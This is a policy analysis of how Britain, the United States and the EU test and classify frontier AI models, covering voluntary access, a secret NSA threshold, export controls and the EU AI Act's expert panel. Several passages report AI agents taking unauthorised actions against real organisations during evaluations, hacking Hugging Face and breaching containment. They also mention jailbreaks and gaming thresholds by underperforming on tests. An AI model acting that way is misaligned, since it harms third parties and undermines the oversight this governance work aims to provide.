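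By September the arrangement was in doubt. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit one. OpenAI did give the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it in November. A week after that test, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relied on the companies' goodwill and that its access had been under threat.

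The institute has also had a safety failure, in which AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It published a report on the incident, investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack, and tightened its security. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), grouped the incident with similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Before handing over a model, a developer could fairly ask how an outside tester will contain it. That is a reason to set security standards for testers, but a weak reason to leave companies' models untested, since the companies have had similar incidents.

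In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That overstates the case, because OpenAI did not choose or pay for the Zero Energy range. But OpenAI chose whether to take part, and a company that expected a bad result could have declined.

### What the Commons committee asked for

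On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The cross-party committee of MPs praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ".

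Zero Energy did not raise that last problem, because the institute agreed with OpenAI. If the institute had found that a model rated High was really Critical, it could have published the finding, but OpenAI could still have released the model. The committee therefore also lists the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision. Caulkins and colleagues wanted much the same division for drug harms, with experts describing the harm and elected people deciding how much it matters. At present, AI companies both assess the risks of their models and decide which risks are acceptable.

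The committee acknowledges that Britain has no jurisdiction over the American and Chinese companies that develop most of the most advanced models. A statutory power would work mainly as a condition of selling in Britain. It could not easily reach a model that a company keeps for its own use, or one whose weights anyone can download. A firm might also delay its British release to avoid an inspection, or share less informally once its lawyers were involved. The power would probably have modest results for these reasons, but the voluntary system is still unreliable because a company can refuse an inspection without giving up the British market.

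The government usually has two months to answer a committee, so its formal reply is due in January 2027. Before the report came out, the minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, only that the full range of possible interventions was under consideration. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies, in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne told him that the guardrails echoed the committee's report.

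According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent, offered them evaluations by Britain's institute, and hoped to reach an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Budget had also provided another £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI and defending schools and hospitals against attack. The announcement included no power to make a company hand over a model. An international agreement could eventually reach American firms in a way that a British statute cannot, but until there is one, the institute can test their models only with their consent.

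None of the committee's ten gaps concerns the institute's independence from ministers. Burnham launched his proposals by quoting a letter in which the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing its uncertainty. He had the letter published the same afternoon, so everyone could check what the experts had told him. But the institute had written to him privately, and he decided when its warning became public. A prime minister who found the warning inconvenient could have withheld it, and no statute would have required him to publish it or explain why he disagreed.

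## The United States in 2026: the AI testing centre and the secret threshold

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the American government. In June 2026 President Trump assigned the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than CAISI, to decide which models count as dangerous, using a secret threshold. That year CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a danger during a contract dispute.

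### Two directors in three months

The Biden administration created the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and AI companies work with it voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre kept testing models. It has about 30 staff and a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's institute has almost six times as much money, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

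In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and dropped him within days. A department official confirmed the change to Mitchell, explaining only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites the *Washington Post* as reporting that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer also attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

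A recent employee of a firm whose models the centre tests has a conflict of interest, and the department could have defended a rule against appointing one. But it stated no such rule, and Burns's career was already known when it chose him. If the reports are right, the episode resembles the British vetting of 2019, when ministers rejected candidates for the drug advisory council without saying why.

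His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation, and an official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In April the department had announced Fall as the centre's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, and its statement to Mitchell didn't mention a short stay. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. The permanent post was still empty in early November.

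### The end of publication

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website a few days later. Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that people familiar with the matter told CNN the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. Transformer found no official explanation.

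The account of the instruction to stop publishing test results also comes from unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gold later reported that the White House had also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. A White House official responded to CNN in general terms, saying that the president's team was working closely together to balance innovation and security. There is firmer evidence that the reports stopped. In August members of Congress asked why they had, and in November the Associated Press found that they had not resumed.

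Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd supported the order and praised the NSA's expertise, but he pointed out that CAISI's published studies of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible". His argument is hard to dismiss as hostility to the president, and it shows that withholding such studies harms security as well as openness.

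CAISI's tests had limited force even before June. Transformer notes that nobody in the government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's institute found, but none from CAISI.

### Section 3 of the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, set a 60-day deadline for the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency). They had to consult several others, including NIST. The section does not name CAISI.

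Clause (a) directs them to build a classified benchmarking process that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

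The wording leaves unclear which determination the director makes. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no outsider could then catch a mistake. The second reading fits the grammar better, because the preceding sentence is about the threshold. Under both readings, the director makes the final decision on each model.

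Clause (b) covers what happens to a model near the threshold. The agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies

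The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The 30 days are also a maximum, and Rosen and O'Brien want evaluators to have the full period because outside testers have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A later section says the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that disputes its designation or a rival that suspects favouritism cannot rely on the order in court.

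The scheme has two tiers, covered and not covered, and very light consequences. The designation mainly determines which models participating developers are asked to share, whereas placing a drug in Schedule I exposes people to prison. A light scheme is easier to defend for a new technology and may persuade companies to take part, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines or the criteria turn out to be narrow. Rosen and O'Brien welcome the order overall but would add biological weapons and automated AI research to the tests. They would also include models that a company keeps for its own use, which may never trigger the access period because it is tied to a planned release.

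### The framework that stayed private

On 3 August an official said the voluntary framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House would not release the framework, although it is unclassified, Constantin reported the same day in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had read a draft.

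In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shown the text in advance to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for the documents. The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

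There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the scheme but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it. Companies will share more about unreleased products if they trust the government to keep the details private. Some officials also defend a loose, unpublished arrangement as flexible, since a detailed rule might be out of date within months.

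Most of this applies to the test questions and the exact threshold, and doesn't justify withholding a framework that the government has not classified. Without helping hackers, officials could publish how companies apply, who takes part in the decision, what kinds of ability count, how many models they have designated and who the trusted partners are. Britain's AI Security Institute published the success rates, times and costs of its Zero Energy tests without revealing a usable attack.

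The main argument against secrecy is that it hides both mistakes and favours. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, the auditor that exposed the DEA's lack of written procedures. Agencies that approve medicines or cars publish their criteria and leave a record that courts and journalists can examine. In the MDMA case, such a record let judges see the rubber-stamping. If a White House aide pressed the NSA to spare one company's model or to designate another's, nobody outside could tell from the result. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, calls such an arrangement "fertile ground for corruption".

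Secrecy also favours companies that have read the framework, since they can prepare for the review while others must guess. This is a form of industry capture, even without bribes or lobbying, because officials shape the rules in conversation with some of the firms they will apply to, and the others never get a chance to object.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which research centres that work under contract for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models. Their staff already work in secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they take no money from the developers. Officials would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The proposal answers the main argument for secrecy, since the assessors could see everything. But it is better at catching honest errors than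 political pressure, because the Pentagon would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* attributes the controls to a suspicion that a group linked to China had got into Mythos 5 and to an alleged way of "jailbreaking" the models, or getting round their safety features. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the controls in effect created a licensing regime. Clause (c) did not prevent this, because it only specifies what section 3 does not authorise, and the Commerce Department's export powers come from elsewhere.

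Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger was real. Anthropic called the action overblown and not grounded in technical facts. A White House official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the government had never wanted this outcome and that "our hands were tied". The two sides eventually settled the dispute, and the models returned.

CAISI was well placed to judge the technical dispute. By Transformer's account, it seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do, but neither the test nor the briefing had much effect. The decision resulted from a contest for influence among cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders. A government that fears a hostile state has obtained a dangerous model needs to act within days, and the US government may have had intelligence it could not reveal. But it could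 have published a short assessment once the models were back on sale. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether officials overrode the experts, ignored them or agreed with them.

### A danger label in a contract dispute

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a danger some months earlier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory to agree to work on classified military networks, in late 2024. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted no such restrictions, and in early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems.

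Unlike a tier, this label applies to the company rather than to a model. But it is an official finding of danger with legal consequences, and several facts suggest it did not come from a study of Anthropic's products. The NSA, part of Hegseth's department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by May the White House was moving back towards the company because its models were too powerful to ignore. In August Trump reportedly no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security, while Hegseth's department was still defending the label in court.

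The Pentagon has a serious argument. A military that depends on a model needs to know that the supplier will not change or restrict it during an operation. But any company that runs its own model could do this, so the argument applies to many suppliers besides the one that had just refused the Pentagon's terms.

The Pentagon had used two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic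 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both courts could be right, since a risk may be real even if the official who announces it is acting out of anger. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June export controls. But the two laws gave Hegseth the power to declare a company dangerous while his department was negotiating with it, and any such declaration will look like a bargaining move, whatever the evidence. Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness, because the NSA's director, who answers to Hegseth, decides whether Anthropic's next model is a covered frontier model. Nothing public suggests that the director has misused this position, but because the threshold is classified, a director who judged fairly could not prove it.

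### The White House moves closer

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

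The testing centre moved closer to the president at about the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, citing a White House official, that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the pair six months earlier to help run the centre, which would mean the White House became involved at about the time Burns was removed. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quotes two former officials who said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had formally established the Force and had commissioned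 a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

An expert body can be close to a head of government without being captured. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The chief technology officer of Britain's institute is also the prime minister's AI adviser, but the institute publishes test results, so readers can check whether its findings change when ministers' wishes do. The American centre has no permanent director, publishes nothing and reports through an informal channel. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the AI industry.

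### What Congress has been offered

In September ARI (2026) and many other groups urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. Members of Congress and others have proposed several schemes, which differ most on who would decide how dangerous a particular model is.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who tests or checks | Who places a model in a tier |
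|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | NSA's director with other agencies | government agencies, in secret | NSA's director |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House bill) | developers, for their own models | CAISI, by agreement with developers | the developer |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | developers, subject to audit | private auditors licensed by CAISI | the developer |
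| Cantwell's framework (Senate) | NIST | government, outside testers and auditors | undecided |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | several agencies jointly | federal examiners inside the companies | undecided |

The two House measures would strengthen CAISI without making it a classification body. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write the centre's existing work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one, but Transformer notes that they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft stalled because it would have overridden state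 AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept.

Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from politics, because an administration could not easily abolish it. But a law that only listed the centre's duties would not have stopped the Commerce Department from replacing Burns, or the White House from telling the centre to stop publishing. To do that, the law would also have had to limit dismissals and require publication.

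Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, with closer review of those that show dangerous abilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. Government and outside testers would test them continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies comply. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who would have national security experts run the biological and nuclear weapons tests and outside groups test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework has no legislative text, and Cantwell's staff have not yet settled the penalties. Its main advantage over the executive order is that it gives the standards to a civilian agency with a technical culture, but somebody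 would still have to decide which models need the closer review.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document that circulated in November without an author's name, proposes the most explicit tier system. Its tiers are modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

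Federal examiners would also work inside the leading AI companies, as they do in large banks and nuclear power plants, with full access to facilities and models. While a company is still building a model, they would check whether the model's safeguards match its risk. This would deal with the problem Britain's institute faces, that companies can refuse its tests, and could cover models that companies never release. Their remit would exclude content moderation and business decisions, which removes one obvious way for an administration to use the examiners against a company it dislikes.

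The document describes who would define the levels, but leaves open whether the company, the examiners or an agency in Washington would assign a level to a given model. A firm that graded itself could choose the level that suited it and then meet all the safeguards for that level. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to see its risks as the company does, a familiar worry in banking. Publishing each model's level would limit the harm from both problems, because a rival, a journalist or a committee of Congress could compare the level with the model's known abilities.

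Two other proposals go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A ban also needs a classification, because someone must decide when a model has become superintelligent. If that person were a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, the decision would be highly exposed to politics.

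## The European Union's scientific panel and its systemic-risk category

The European Union's AI Act has one higher tier for general-purpose AI models, which it calls "systemic risk". The threshold for this tier and the procedure for applying it are set out in the published law, whereas in the United States an intelligence agency designates dangerous models by a secret threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the decisions through its AI Office. Since June 2026 it has had a panel of 60 outside experts who can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. As of late November, the Commission had not reported receiving one.

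### How a model enters the tier

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the tier. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof, whereas an agency that wants to control a new drug normally has to make the case itself.

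The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the computing power or money that training took, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools also count, according to a Q&A the Commission published in 2025.

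The Act does not weight these criteria. Recital 111 refers only to an "overall assessment", so two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, as they can under the eight factors in American drug law. The criteria also mix evidence of hazard, such as test results, with evidence of exposure, such as the number of users, much as the 2010 drug ranking did. An earlier compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, set numerical thresholds for both training compute and business users. In the final Act, only the compute threshold creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities.

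A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. These waits are short compared with the 22 years that NORML's marijuana petition took under drug law, but a model may be close to obsolete after six months. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the systemic-risk category, while protecting trade secrets.

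### What the tier requires

The systemic-risk tier adds to a provider's duties but does not in itself keep a model off the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists their extra duties as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. It appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI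 risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and request changes. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Commission could not yet fine developers when it first sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it waited months before the company agreed in June. British MPs want their government to have a similar power over access to models.

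The AI Office's capacity is more doubtful. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three advocacy groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computing power and evaluation results.

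### Why use a compute threshold

A commissioner who wanted to spare a favoured company could dispute whether its model "meaningfully" helps an attacker, but not whether training compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. Changing the threshold requires a formal legal act that applies to every developer. Underperforming on a test also cannot conceal a model's training compute. The weak points are the developer's own report of its training compute, which outsiders can seldom check, and the "exceptional" argument, which lets the Commission make a judgement about a single company's model.

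The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is a poor measure of danger. Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a rival with a better algorithm reaches the same ability with 5 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes systemic risk only for the first model, although the two are equally capable. The threshold also doesn't distinguish among the models above it. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, as Critical for cyberattack, yet both presumably used far more than 10²⁵ operations and so belong in the same European tier.

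The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In its 2025 answers, the Commission said it aims to keep singling out the most advanced models, which is different from singling out the dangerous ones. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ because dozens of companies had passed 10²⁵, the models in between would lose the presumption without becoming any safer.

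Combining a fixed threshold with a power to designate is still sensible. The threshold settles most cases without argument, and designation can catch an efficient model that the threshold misses. But political pressure would be most effective in the discretionary cases, where the Commission decides how much each criterion counts. Independent scientific advice also matters most in those cases.

### The members and their interests

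Article 68 of the Act creates the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules. The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It appointed 60 members, the most the regulation allows. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity.

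Each EU country, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, should have at least one national on the panel if a suitable person applies, and none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The list published by the European Commission has 49 such members, one more than required, and includes someone from all 27 EU countries. The 11 members from elsewhere include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and two Americans. National quotas can exclude a better-qualified applicant, but they make it harder for the Commission to fill the panel from a single social circle.

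Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) applied the same test at the time of application, but set no waiting period for people who had recently left a company, such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. Applicants had to declare their jobs, consultancies, research funding and expert testimony from the previous five years. They also had to declare patents, the relevant interests of close family members, and current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 in one company or carrying at least 5% of the votes. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

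Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, and they can reject the applicant, exclude a member from certain meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a vote. IARC similarly restricts "invited specialists", but it bars them from every evaluation, whereas the Commission decides case by case. The regulation's list of documents to publish does not include these restrictions, so an outsider may know that a member has an interest without knowing what the Commission did about it.

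The rules are least clear about people who work for outside evaluators. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. An evaluator may depend on developers for access, and sometimes for money, even if none of its staff has a personal contract with a developer. The declaration form covers support to a member's research organisation, so these ties should become public. Barring everyone who has them would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A sensible rule would let people with such ties advise on methods but keep them out of votes on models from companies their employers work with.

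None of these rules covers ties to the Commission itself. In August 2026 the Commission announced that Professor Alessandro Abate of Oxford had become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, and an Alessandro Abate was still on the list of panel members in November. If this is the same person, one of the experts who vote on alerts also advises the office that receives them. The regulation does address a narrower case. When the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the work could affect that person's independence on a current panel task and, if so, reassign that task.

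### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, which it can do if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The process has five steps.

1. **Preparation.** Members may start an alert at any time on their own initiative, without the Commission's permission.
2. **Vote.** At least a simple majority of the whole panel must approve it, which means 31 members when all 60 seats are filled. A vote of 30 to 10 would therefore fail.
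3. **Contents.** The alert must name a point of contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, according to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.
4. **Review.** The AI Office must process the alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
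5. **Decision.** The AI Office decides whether to request documents, evaluate the model or ask the company for changes. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents national governments. If it decides not to act, it must close the alert.

The Commission has to consider an alert but does not have to act on it. Recital 163 describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the operative text says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Commission also decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, under the criteria in Annex XIII.

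The two-week limit is short by the standards of drug control. Britain's government had still not answered its advisers' report on ketamine almost four months after receiving it. But the regulation does not limit how many times the AI Office can ask for more information, so the office could delay a decision if it wanted to avoid one.

The regulation does not require an alert to record minority views or the vote count. An alert that passed by 31 to 29 could look the same as one that passed by 60 to 0, although the Commission would have good reason to treat them differently. The majority could include the dissenters' arguments as other relevant information, and the panel could require this in its rules of procedure. Those rules may also allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal typically passes unless members object by a deadline. That would make it easier to reach 31 votes, but some could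 come from members who had not read the evidence.

The panel also cannot demand documents from a company. The rapporteur, the panel member who is lead author for a task, can ask the AI Office to do so if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it with reasons. If it obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see them, so most of the members who vote on an alert would rely on their colleagues' summary. Trade secrets need some protection, especially with 60 readers, but the restriction gives a great deal of influence to the rapporteur, whom the Commission's staff choose.

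### What the panel has done

The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began on 2 August. By then the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their models, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures.

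The incidents also raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, as Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintained that the law covers a model's whole life cycle, in an interview carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The panel held a special meeting with her the same day, 9 October, to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

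After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, and discussed the scope of its work on evaluations, cyberattack, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

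The Commission's accounts of these meetings mention no qualified alerts or resulting designations, which is not surprising after four months of enforcement. An alert that a model from OpenAI or Anthropic belonged in the tier would add little, since their leading models almost certainly exceed the compute threshold. The panel could have issued an alert about a concrete risk after the hacking incidents, but the usual first result is a request for information, and the Commission was already sending those. Alerts will be more useful for capable models below the threshold, or when the Commission is reluctant to act.

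The panel has therefore influenced enforcement so far by advising the AI Office. Outsiders know about this advice only from the Commission's summaries, so they cannot tell which of the experts' questions the office left out. Quiet cooperation is probably more productive than formal alerts while both sides are learning the job, but it leaves less of a record to examine if they later come into conflict.

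### How much the Commission controls

The Commission selects the panel's members, appoints the chair and vice-chair the panel recommends, and decides who works on each task. Its AI Office and its research service provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented its own priorities and invited members to suggest topics for the two sides to discuss. The experts receive fees only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they would not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

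Panel members have better protection against dismissal than Britain's drug advisers. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence, declarations of interest or confidentiality, but it does not list public disagreement with the Commission as a ground. Article 68 also forbids members to take instructions from anyone. But the call for applications added a vaguer ground, for members "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's discussions. That wording is meant for people who stop attending, but an official could stretch it to cover a member whom colleagues find disruptive. The regulation does not provide for a hearing before dismissal. The Commission also needs no grounds to leave a critic off the panel when the two-year term ends in 2028.

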